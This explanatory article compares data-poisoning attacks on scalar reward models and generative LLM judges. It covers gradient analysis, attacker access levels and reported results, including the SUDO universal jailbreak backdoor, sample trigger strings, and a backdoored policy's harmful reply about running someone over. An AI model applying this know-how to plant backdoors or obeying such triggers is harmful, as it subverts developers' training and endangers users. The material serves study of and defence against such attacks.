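# Poisoning of Scalar Reward Models and Generative Judges Compared

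## Scalar reward models, generative judges and what poisoning means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the answers of a language model. Developers use these ratings during training to teach the language model which kinds of answer to give more often. Two designs are in wide use. A scalar reward model returns a single number for an answer. A generative judge, also known as a generative reward model or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that follows instructions to evaluate an answer and writes its verdict, often after a critique. Both can learn from labelled examples. In an attack that security researchers call data poisoning, an attacker corrupts some of those examples, which can teach either design to favour answers that carry a hidden signal.

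### Where the reward enters training

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web. Post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on good examples of questions and answers. Then they collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against that reward model.

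The middle step uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the original policy, and a value model. The frozen copy is used to penalise the policy for drifting too far from the original, and the value model estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. A more recent algorithm, GRPO, drops the value model and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

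The reward model is the only one of these models that carries information about what people prefer. A fault in it affects every batch of training. The penalty for drifting limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the direction it moves in.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A poisoning experiment with DPO therefore measures damage to the policy, but does not show how the same data would have affected a reward model.

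### The scalar reward model

Developers usually build a scalar reward model by adding a small linear layer, the head, to a language model that already follows instructions. The head turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number, the reward r.

The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength and treats observed preferences as noisy evidence of those strengths. For two answers with rewards r1 and r2, the probability that the first wins is

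P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For each pair of answers, training a scalar reward model minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r_chosen − r_rejected is the margin. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the margin unchanged, so a reward of 3 means little without another reward to compare it with. The annotator's label affects this formula only by determining which answer is "chosen" and which is "rejected".

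Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Answer A is eleven minutes, answer B is three, and the annotator has marked A as better. The scalar model processes the prompt with each answer separately and returns, say, 1.9 for A and 0.4 for B. The margin is 1.5, the implied probability that A wins is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. Training on this pair widens the margin. Later, during reinforcement learning, the model scores answers one at a time, without using the pairs.

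### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps its ordinary output layer, reads the same pair and writes its evaluation as text. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of backdoors in such judges, lists four inputs: the instruction, the response to it, a reference answer, and a rubric (the written criteria for grading). The judge then writes feedback and a score. A pointwise judge grades one response, for instance from 1 to 5, and a pairwise judge picks the better of two. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a listwise form that ranks more than two.

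For the egg question, a pairwise judge receives one text containing the grading instructions, the question, both answers and perhaps a rubric about factual accuracy. It might write that eleven minutes sets the yolk while three leaves it runny, and then output the letter A. A pointwise judge would receive only the first answer and might end its critique with a 5. Because the pairwise judge receives both answers in one context, its verdict can depend on which answer comes first, a weakness the scalar model does not share.

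Some judges are general-purpose models that are given instructions but no further training. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which calls for a short comparison and then a verdict of A, B or C (a tie), with a warning against being swayed by the order or length of the answers. Other judges are fine-tuned on evaluation data. Tong and colleagues, for instance, train a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on Feedback-Collection, a dataset of responses scored from 1 to 5.

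The simplest way to fine-tune a generative judge is to train it to raise the probability of the correct label token, A or B, given all the text before it. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents this method alongside the Bradley–Terry loss. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning. It lets the judge reason freely, then gives it a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label, 0 if it does not, and −1 if the output breaks the required format. The label therefore affects the critique only through the final verdict.

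For an attacker the difference between prompted and fine-tuned judges is large. A fine-tuned judge has a dataset of its own to corrupt, often a public one. A judge that is only prompted has no such dataset, which leaves the training data of the underlying model, a far bigger and less predictable target. (Attacks on what the judge reads at the moment of grading are another matter, and need no poisoned data at all.)

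A written verdict also has to be converted into a number before reinforcement learning can use it. A pointwise judge gives a score directly. For a pairwise judge, *RRC* describes the usual method as comparing each sampled answer with a reference answer from the current policy and using the probability of the winning letter as the reward. This works poorly when the judge reasons first, because the probabilities tend to collapse and are then a poor measure of how much better one answer is. *RRC* instead counts how many rival answers each answer beats. Pairwise comparison also takes a lot of computation inside a training loop, and *IRPM* (2026) gives this as its reason for training a pointwise judge.

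### How the two compare when nobody has tampered with the data

Any estimate of the damage from poisoning needs a baseline, and the most useful one comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA. They collected 40,476 comparisons across general chat, science, code and thirteen natural languages, each labelled by three to five independent annotators. They trained both scalar reward models and generative judges on this data, and the judges write a critique before giving a score.

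They tested on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a good answer with a copy into which its makers have put an error, sometimes of a single word, and varies length and formatting so that style can mislead. JudgeBench pairs correct with incorrect answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Comparing best with best, the generative judge led by 84.2% to 82.4% on RM-Bench and by 75.1% to 73.7% on JudgeBench. Those four figures do not all come from models with the same training subset, however. Lined up by subset, the accuracies (in per cent) look like this:

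| Training subset | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| General, science and code | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The generative judge is ahead in five of six comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.2 points. With the multilingual subset, it scores 91.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics against the scalar model's 82.4%, but it trails on chat, 77.2% to 86.2%. Averaging 32 judgments per answer raises its best results to 85.5% and 78.6%. But even one judgment takes more than a hundred times the computation of a scalar score, and the NVIDIA team considers the generative judge much less practical for reinforcement learning.

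The comparison has a flaw. The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but an attempt to build the generative judge from the same model failed, so the team switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model trained in step-by-step reasoning. Some of the lead may come from that different starting model.

*RRC* removes this difficulty on a smaller scale. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same three-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference dataset, and the generative version was clearly better at ranking answers on the same two benchmarks. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used each model to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. They call the result preliminary, though it agrees with earlier work that they cite. It matters for poisoning because ranking accuracy is evidently only a rough guide to what a policy learns from a reward.

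The amount of training data also matters a lot. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, a single eight-billion-parameter model averages 77.6 across three benchmarks when it gives its verdict in the first token and 84.2 when it reasons first. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of the same size and family, reaches 83.2, but it was trained on some 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 examples.

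Other evaluations rank scalar models higher. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 models on prompts that call for a particular style of answer. A scalar model came first, picking the better of two answers 69.97% of the time. A general-purpose seven-billion-parameter model used as a judge scored between 43.77% and 66.81%, depending on how the testers extracted its score. The lowest figure came from pointwise grading, where a tie counts as a miss. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also has scalar-type classifiers in most of the top places, though generative models did better on reasoning, and Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail on such tests. Differences in training probably explain much of this disagreement. General models used as judges tend to lose to specialised scalar models, while judges with dedicated training, especially with reasoning, match or beat them, so neither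 design is obviously weak to begin with.

### What the attacker plants, and what the attacker controls

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has altered. In the attacks of most interest here, the alteration includes a trigger, which is a word, phrase or style that later switches on a planted behaviour, called the backdoor. Without the trigger, the model should behave normally.

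In the egg example, the attacker might insert the meaningless string "cf" into the three-minute answer and label that answer as the better one. If the attacker adds enough such pairs on unrelated topics, "cf" becomes the one feature that predicts the label across all of them. To poison a pointwise judge, the attacker would instead give a grade of 5 to a poor response containing "cf". Tong and colleagues use "cf" as a trigger, and they also try triggers based on sentence structure and writing style, which are harder to spot.

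The size of an attack can be measured by the poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has corrupted, or by the poison count, the number of corrupted examples. The same count can mean very different rates. About 400 corrupted comparisons would be 1% of HelpSteer3-Preference but 0.002% of a set of 20 million.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases in which the model gives the verdict the attacker wants, though definitions vary between studies. *BadJudge* defines it as the frequency of the top score. Because a clean judge also gives some top scores, this rate means little without the rate before the attack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A study of scalar reward models can measure it against held-out human preferences, whereas *BadJudge* measures exact agreement with the scores of another model, GPT-4o-mini, which may be wrong.

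The strength of the evidence from an attack depends on how much power the experimenters gave the attacker. Tong and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a judge's training data.

An attacker with minimal access chooses only the inputs. The real-world case is web poisoning, where someone posts text and hopes that a crawler will collect it. Attackers can improve their chances by buying expired domains that a published dataset still links to. They cannot choose the label their text will receive, but a very good answer that contains the trigger will probably earn a high grade without tampering with the labels. To simulate this, the experimenters drew a random subset of the data and inserted the trigger only into responses that already had the top score.

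With partial access, the attacker also controls the labels. A malicious annotator has this kind of access, and some data collection makes the attack easy because the same person writes the instruction and then rates the two replies. The annotator cannot choose which part of the dataset to corrupt. The simulation inserts the trigger into a random subset and sets every label there to the top score. Scores in Feedback-Collection are evenly spread, so roughly a fifth of those labels already had the top score.

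With full access, the attacker also chooses which examples to poison. At this level, the experimenters alter only responses graded below the top, so that the trigger alone accounts for the new grade. In practice, the attacker could be an insider, a compromised participant in collaborative training, or someone who trains a judge that the victim then downloads. Tong and colleagues concede that this level of access is impractical and include it for completeness. An attacker who supplies finished weights doesn't need to limit the amount of poison, so these results are best read as an upper bound on what corrupted data can do.

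The same scale applies to a scalar reward model, whose inputs are a prompt and two answers and whose label is the choice between those answers.

Three factors affect which kind of model is easier to corrupt: how many poisoned examples the attacker needs, as a count and as a rate; how well the backdoor stays hidden from people who inspect the training data, the scores or, for a judge, the written critiques; and how much accuracy the poisoned model keeps on clean inputs, since a visible drop would raise suspicion. No published experiment appears to train both kinds on the same poisoned data, so the answers have to come from separate studies that use different models, datasets and definitions of success.

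## How one poisoned example changes each kind of model

The training formulas give reasons to expect the two kinds of model to respond differently to the same poisoned example. These reasons are theoretical, but each leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

### The push on a scalar reward model

Training changes a model's parameters step by step, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient gives that direction and the size of the push. For a scalar reward model the loss on one pair is −log σ(d), where d is the margin, r_chosen − r_rejected. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to d is

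−σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / σ(d) = −(1 − σ(d)) = −σ(−d).

The chain rule then gives the gradient for the parameters:

∇L = −σ(−d) · ∇(r_chosen − r_rejected).

A training step therefore raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−d). This weight is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected answer being better. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 when the model scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) mistakenly places the largest gradients at pairs with similar scores.

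Suppose an attacker adds "cf" to a bad answer and labels it as the better one, and the model scores it 2 points below the good answer. The margin is then d = −2, the loss is 2.13 and the weight is 0.88. A clean pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points has a weight of only 0.12, so the poisoned pair counts about seven times as much in the update. If training on such pairs then teaches the model to add 5 points for "cf", the margin becomes 3, and the loss and weight both fall to 0.05. More poison of the same kind then changes the model little. Lambert notes that developers usually go through preference data only once, to avoid overfitting. The weight on a poisoned pair therefore falls mainly because the model has already trained on other pairs with the same trigger.

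A simplified reward shows why the model would learn to reward the trigger rather than bad answers in general. Let r = f + b·t, where f depends on the content of the answer, t is 1 if the answer contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and b is the bonus for the trigger. In a poisoned pair only the chosen answer has t = 1, so the pair pushes b upwards with weight σ(−d). In a clean pair neither answer has the trigger, so the gradient for b is zero. Clean pairs therefore never lower b, but they do counteract any push towards rewarding bad content. If this picture is roughly right, the model should stay accurate on clean inputs, and the number of poisoned pairs should matter more than their share of the data, because clean pairs don't undo the bonus. Both conclusions hold only approximately, because real networks use the same parameters for many purposes.

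The size of the gradient also depends on how differently the model represents the two answers. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the gradient at the head equals the weight multiplied by the distance between the hidden states of the two answers, and that a similar bound holds for the rest of the network. Among pairs with nearly the same weight, the gradients still grew with distance. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off. Two copies of one answer, with "cf" added to one of them, differ only in the trigger but may produce a small gradient. Two very different answers produce a larger gradient, but more of it goes into differences unrelated to the trigger.

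An attacker who can only change labels makes a pair that pushed one way with weight σ(−d) push the other way with weight σ(d). These weights always add up to 1, so the size of the shift in the gradient doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this for a simplified form of DPO and report a similar identity for linear reward models. They also derive a minimum number of flips, which grows in proportion to the clean gradient that the attacker has to cancel. That gradient is a sum over the clean data, so a preference that many clean pairs support takes many flips to overturn, while a trigger that never occurs in the clean data has no such support to overcome.

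*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier with limited effect on clean performance. The attacker places the example in a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions hardly overlaps with the clean data, and gives it a very large norm (the length of the vector). The norm in the theorem grows with the number of clean examples, because small overlaps can add up. An attacker who poisons text can't set the norm freely, because they choose only the words. The model computes the hidden state, and most current language models normalise its length before the last layer. It would therefore take many ordinary examples to have the same effect as the single large one in the proof.

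### Why a trigger in the prompt is harder to learn

The simple bonus works only if the trigger is in one of the two answers. If it is in the prompt, both answers receive the bonus, and the margin is

d = (f_chosen + b) − (f_rejected + b) = f_chosen − f_rejected.

The bonus cancels out of the margin, so its gradient is zero and the model can't learn it from any number of poisoned pairs. The model has to learn an interaction instead, for example r = f + t·g, where t now marks a trigger in the prompt and g measures a property of the answer, such as harmfulness. The margin then contains g_chosen − g_rejected, which doesn't cancel. The poisoned pairs must share that property, since unrelated flaws would give the model nothing consistent to learn.

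A bonus that depends only on the prompt would not help the attacker. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/τ), where π_ref is the original model's probability, r is the reward, and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The bonus multiplies this value by the same factor for every answer, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

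So a scalar reward model should need more poisoned examples to learn a trigger in the prompt than one in the answer. This prediction would be wrong if, with the same data and model, both triggers needed the same number of examples. The main backdoor experiment on scalar reward models hides a secret word in the prompt, so it attempts the harder of the two attacks.

A pointwise judge trains on one answer at a time, so the effect of a trigger in the question doesn't cancel out. The judge can learn to write a 5 whenever the trigger is there. But then every answer to that question gets a 5, none beats the group's average, and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. The attack would count as a complete success by the usual measure, but it wouldn't steer the policy toward any particular behavior.

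If a pairwise judge sees the answers in random order, a trigger in the prompt cannot predict whether A or B should win, so this judge also has to learn how the trigger interacts with the content. An attacker who always labels A as the winner can teach it a crude preference for whichever answer comes first. When the trigger is in one of the answers, the judge has to name the position of the answer that contains it. This is more complicated than adding a bonus to a score, so the scalar model looks easier to poison in this case. The difference may be small, however, since a pretrained language model can already tell which of two texts contains a given string. The prediction that the scalar model is easier to poison would be wrong if, with the answers shuffled, the same number of poisoned examples worked equally well on both models.

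### One verdict among two hundred tokens

The usual way to fine-tune a judge on written critiques is to train it to predict each token of the critique and verdict from everything before it. At each position the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score z_v, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u). If y is the token in the training data, the loss is

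−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_u).

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p_y − 1 for the training token y and p_v for every other token v. Training therefore raises the training token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y. Standard fine-tuning averages this loss over all positions in the response (*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, 2026).

If a pairwise judge writes only A or B and gives other tokens almost no probability, then p_A = σ(z_A − z_B), and when the label is A the weight is σ(−(z_A − z_B)). This is the scalar model's formula with the gap between the two logits in place of the margin, so a judge that writes no critique responds to a wrong label in nearly the same way as a scalar model.

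Suppose the judge writes a 200-token critique followed by a one-token verdict, and the attacker has flipped only the verdict. If the judge gives the flipped verdict a probability of 0.12, the loss on that token is 2.13 and the weight is 0.88, as in the scalar example. Averaging over all 201 tokens reduces these values to 0.011 and 0.0044. By this argument, the judge should be harder to corrupt than the scalar model, and longer critiques should make it harder still.

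The closest test of dilution comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset in which the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer. They averaged the loss on the reasoning and the loss on the answer separately, so that length no longer determined how much each counted, and gradually halved the weight on the reasoning. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but only by 0.15 to 2.4 points. In the case with the largest gain, the share of outputs without a properly marked answer also fell from 4.76% to 2.78%, which could account for most of the improvement. Dilution seems real, but far weaker than the 150-fold difference in length suggests.

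This is partly because most tokens in a long critique are easy to predict and change the model only slightly. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that after fine-tuning on long reasoning, a small fraction of tokens with high loss provides the main training signal. A verdict that contradicts the 200 tokens before it would be one of those tokens.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also weakens the argument. Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, so a gradient 200 times smaller gives a step 200 times smaller. Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each parameter's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size, so the step stays almost the same if every gradient shrinks by a factor of 200. Adam's correction is incomplete for parameters that affect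 both the critique and the verdict, because the critique's gradients enlarge the divisor. It works best for parameters that matter mostly for the verdict or the trigger.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent learned infrequent words more slowly than frequent ones, while Adam was less sensitive to frequency. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies the same imbalance in a minimal mathematical model, for a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Neither setting quite matches that of a poisoned judge, whose verdict tokens are common and whose trigger is rare. A direct test of dilution would keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary the length of the critique. If attack success did not fall as critiques grew longer, dilution would not be protecting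 the judge.

### Flipping the verdict or rewriting the critique

An attacker who controls the judge's training text can also rewrite the critique. The probability that a pointwise judge gives a triggered answer a 5 is a sum over all the critiques it might write:

P(5 | trigger) = Σ P(critique | trigger) · P(5 | critique, trigger).

Suppose a clean judge writes a negative critique of a certain bad answer 95% of the time and a favourable one the other 5%. It gives a score of 5 after 1% of the negative critiques and 80% of the favourable ones. The total probability of a score of 5 is then about 5%.

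Flipping only the verdict changes the last factor. The critique in the training text is still negative but the score is now 5, so the judge must learn to disregard its own critique when the trigger is present. If the chance of a 5 after a negative critique rises from 1% to 90%, the total chance of a 5 rises to about 90%. The new information is all in one token, so the dilution argument applies in full. The mismatch is also easy to notice by comparing the critique with the score. Tong and colleagues poisoned their judges this way, changing the scores but not the feedback.

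An attacker who also rewrites the critique changes the other factor, which is how often the judge praises the triggered answer. If the judge does so 95% of the time and scores as it did before, the total is about 76%. The judge doesn't have to learn a new link between critique and score. The poisoned signal is also spread over every word of praise that an honest critique would not contain, rather than confined to one token in 201. Because the critique and the score agree, a reader has to check the praise against the answer to find the poison. The attacker would have more work to do, since every poisoned example needs a plausible false critique, though a language model could write them.

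Some judges, like that of Wu and colleagues, are trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for their verdicts. A corrupted label then rewards every token of any critique that ends in the attacker's verdict, so dilution is less of an obstacle. But the judge has to produce that verdict before training can reward it. If it does so 2% of the time and training samples eight outputs per example, about 85% of poisoned examples will have no rewarded output and will teach the judge nothing about the trigger. A judge that is already reliable should therefore be hard to corrupt with small amounts of poison. An attack that quickly succeeded against a judge that had almost never given the attacker's verdict would be evidence against this.

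### The output layer, the score ceiling and the judge's prior

The scalar model's new head starts with no information about which answers are good, unlike the judge's pretrained output layer, so poisoned pairs help define what a high reward means. This suggests that the scalar model is more vulnerable to poisoning, especially early in training.

The two layers are similar, though. The scalar reward is u·h, where h is the hidden state and u is the head. For a judge that answers only "Yes" or "No", the gap between the logits is (u_Yes − u_No)·h, which is also a linear head, but with a pretrained starting point. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared linear heads with the implicit reward used in DPO, which comes from the probability of the answer's own tokens, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both on the same clean data, using six language models.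 The implicit rewards depended more on surface wording and were less robust to paraphrased or translated answers. The main conclusions about linear heads also held for judges that return the probability of "Yes".

That is evidence that the output layer alone makes little difference, at least for a judge that writes no critique. It also suggests being cautious about poisoning experiments that use DPO. A rare string is a surface cue, so DPO may learn such a trigger more easily than a reward model trained on the same pairs.

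The effect of poisoning also depends on how much of the model is trained. Kusaka and colleagues prove that if only the head is trained, richer features never reduce the number of labels an attacker must flip, and may increase it. This protection can disappear when the rest of the network is trained too. An experimenter could test whether the newness of the head matters by initializing one scalar head from u_Yes − u_No and poisoning both it and an ordinary one. If both needed the same number of poisoned examples, the prediction that newness matters would fail.

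Another reason to expect more harm from the scalar model is that its reward has no upper limit. A trigger worth 5 points can lift a bad answer above an excellent one, and can also raise the excellent one further. If a judge scores from 1 to 5, a trigger can lift a bad answer only to a tie with the best. In the formula for the optimal policy, with τ = 1, a bonus of 5 multiplies the odds of a triggered answer by about 148. When an answer already scores 4 out of 5, the trigger can add at most 1 point, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Only the pattern matters here, because reward units are arbitrary and developers adjust τ to suit them. Once good answers reach the judge's ceiling, adding the trigger to them no longer increases the policy's reward.

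A rating ceiling does not make the backdoor harder to plant. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to assign probabilities to a fixed set of ratings, and its gradient analysis shows that training pushes preferred answers towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom. The paper includes no poisoning test, but training would push a triggered answer with a false label in the same way. So the ceiling should limit the damage to the policy but leave the attack success rate on the judge unchanged. If policies picked up the trigger equally often from both kinds of reward, even on prompts where their answers already scored 5, the ceiling would offer no protection.

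Instruction tuning may also protect the judge. Even before fine-tuning on evaluation data, the judge can read a rubric and recognise that a bad answer does not deserve a 5, and the poison has to overcome that tendency. By this argument, a scalar model should be easier to poison. But developers usually build scalar reward models from instruction-tuned models as well, so the hidden state already contains much of the same knowledge. A model that is good at following instructions may also be quick to learn a rule such as "give a 5 when you see cf". To test whether instruction tuning helps, an experimenter could fine-tune a base model and its instruction-tuned version as judges on the same poisoned data. If the instruction-tuned judge needed no more poisoned examples than the other to learn the rule, instruction tuning would not be protecting it.

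## A secret word in human preference data: backdoored scalar reward models

AI developers pay annotators to write provocative prompts and pick the safer of two replies. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied what a dishonest annotator could do with that job. Their annotator writes a harmful request, adds the secret word SUDO at the end, and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. (On Unix-like systems, "sudo" runs a command with administrator rights.)

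If the attack works, the reward model scores the safe reply higher when a prompt is ordinary, but scores the harmful reply higher when the same prompt ends in SUDO. A language model trained with this reward model should then comply with any harmful request that ends in SUDO, even on topics the attacker never wrote about. Rando and Tramèr call this a universal jailbreak backdoor.

### Reversing the reward model's preference

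Collecting new preferences was too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator by editing the harmlessness part of a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. The annotator who wrote each prompt also chose between the replies, so an attacker in that role has partial access to the data. Rando and Tramèr picked conversations at random, appended SUDO to the prompts and swapped the labels on the two replies.

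They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred replies, added a linear head to each, and trained them as reward models. For simplicity, they also included the poisoned conversations in the fine-tuning data. They claim in a footnote, without giving figures, that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data.

The test set had about 2,200 pairs. They used it once unchanged and once with SUDO at the end of every prompt. The reward model was correct if it gave the higher reward to the reply that the original annotator preferred. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

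| Poison rate | 7B, clean | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, clean | 13B, with SUDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Averaged over the two sizes, a poison rate of 0.5% cut accuracy on triggered pairs from about 75% to 44%, and 4% cut it to about 30%. The lowest rate corresponds to 212 conversations and the highest to 4,253. The paper once misprints the rate for 212 conversations as "0.05%", which would be about 21 conversations in this dataset.

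If SUDO merely confused the reward model, accuracy would fall towards 50%, the result of guessing, and stop there. To fall below 50%, the model has to prefer the reply that people rejected more often than not. Even a complete reversal would not bring accuracy down to zero, because the model disagrees with the annotators on about a quarter of clean pairs, and reversing those choices makes them correct. If a model has a clean accuracy of a, and the trigger reverses a share q of its choices regardless of whether they were right, its accuracy on triggered pairs is

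(1 − q)·a + q·(1 − a) = a − q·(2a − 1).

For the 7B model, this gives a q of about 65% at 0.5% poison, 91% at 4% and 97% at 10%. So at the 0.5% rate, 212 conversations were enough to reverse roughly two thirds of the model's choices. Adding poison beyond 5% achieved so little because, by this formula, the reversal was already almost complete.

Rando and Tramèr also compared the margin on each test pair with and without SUDO. In an unpoisoned model, the two margins rose together. As the poison rate increased, this relationship reversed, and the pairs where the safe reply scored furthest ahead without SUDO came to have the harmful reply clearly ahead with it. This would be expected if the model had learned to reverse how it scores harm when the trigger is present. A trigger in the prompt requires such a reversal because a simple bonus would raise the scores of both replies equally and leave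 the margin unchanged.

Poisoning did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean pairs. The poisoned 7B models were slightly more accurate than the unpoisoned 7B model, and the poisoned 13B models were within 1.6 points of the unpoisoned 13B model. These differences mean little, because the sampling error with 2,200 test pairs is about one point. A developer who tested only on ordinary held-out preferences would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

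A developer who already suspects a particular word can easily test for it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test in which the developer takes a pair that the reward model ranks correctly, adds the suspected trigger to the end of the prompt and scores both replies again. If the ranking reverses, the paper considers a backdoor confirmed, and if it doesn't, the paper concludes that the model has no backdoor with that trigger. One pair seems too little evidence for either conclusion. In the 7B model with 0.5% poison, the trigger left about a third of the choices unchanged, and a pair with nearly equal scores might flip after any small change to the prompt. A developer would need to test many pairs, and would still need to guess the secret word.

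### Which examples and which word the attacker chooses

Rando and Tramèr tested two ways of choosing examples that might let an attacker poison fewer of them, and describe both as performing about as well as random selection on the 7B model. One attack poisoned only the conversations whose replies differed most in harmfulness, according to a clean reward model. The other poisoned only prompts about a single topic, such as murder.

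That is a fair description for rates of 4% and above, where all three attacks reduced accuracy on triggered pairs to between 27% and 30%. But at 0.5%, random selection was the most effective, reducing accuracy to 42.5%, compared with 49.1% for the most harmful conversations and 54.4% for the single topic. At 1%, the single-topic attack was the most effective, at 36.3%. The results table has only one figure for each setting, so some of this variation may come from differences between training runs. There is no consistent sign that careful selection helps, so an ordinary annotator is at little disadvantage compared with an insider.

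The choice of trigger made little difference either. Results were similar for SUDO, a dollar sign, an invented word with digits, a string of random symbols, a row of question marks, "BeHarmfulNow" and "SuperGodModeActivated", so a single ordinary token is enough.

The position of the trigger may matter more. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, put the trigger in the reply instead of the prompt. They placed either "GOOD!" or a short sentence of praise for the question in front of replies in 1% of the training examples, and labelled those replies as preferred. They tested a small GPT-2 model and a 7B LLaMA model on four datasets covering technical questions, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. With the trigger added, replies that should have lost were preferred 82% to 91% of the time.

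In Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 1% poison, the rejected reply won about 58% of the time. The raw figures exaggerate the difference, because a trigger that reverses preferences can reach only about 74% in this dataset, while a trigger that favours one reply can reach 100%. A fairer measure is the share of pairs the model would have ranked correctly without the trigger but ranked wrongly with it. By that measure, the trigger in the prompt flipped about 66% of pairs, and the trigger in the reply flipped 81% to 85% for the 7B model. This fits the prediction that a scalar reward model learns a trigger in the reply more easily, though the two studies used different data and training methods.

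Shen and colleagues found only small losses of clean accuracy. For the 7B model, the average fell from 75.3% to 74.6% with the one-word trigger and to 75.2% with the sentence trigger. The second average is suspicious because accuracy fell by about 2 points on three of the datasets but rose from 83.5% to 88.7% on the fourth, and poisoning would not be expected to improve accuracy. Shen and colleagues doubted that the attack was practical, because most institutions select and guard their training data carefully.

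### Why the policy needed ten times as much poison

A backdoored reward model helps the attacker only if the language model trained against it picks up the same behaviour. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies with PPO, using the poisoned 7B reward models, and generated replies to 224 test prompts with and without SUDO. They then removed SUDO from the prompts so that it couldn't affect the scores, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the replies were.

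At poison rates of 4% and below, SUDO did not act as a universal jailbreak. The backdoor appeared at 5% in both policies and became stronger at 10%. In one test, the user asked whether to run over a person who was blocking the car and wouldn't move. When the prompt ended with SUDO, the 13B policy at 4% poison answered "Sorry, what was that?", while at 5% it answered that running the person over was the only way to clear the path. A rate of 5% means about 2,100 conversations, ten times the number that reversed most of the reward model's choices.

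Between 4% and 5% poison, the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell only from 30.4% to 28.2%, which is too little to explain the threshold. The obstacle must lie mainly in reinforcement learning, where the attacker has much less control. The developer reuses the annotator's prompts at this stage, including those that end in SUDO, but a harmful reply can earn a high reward only if the policy happens to generate one.

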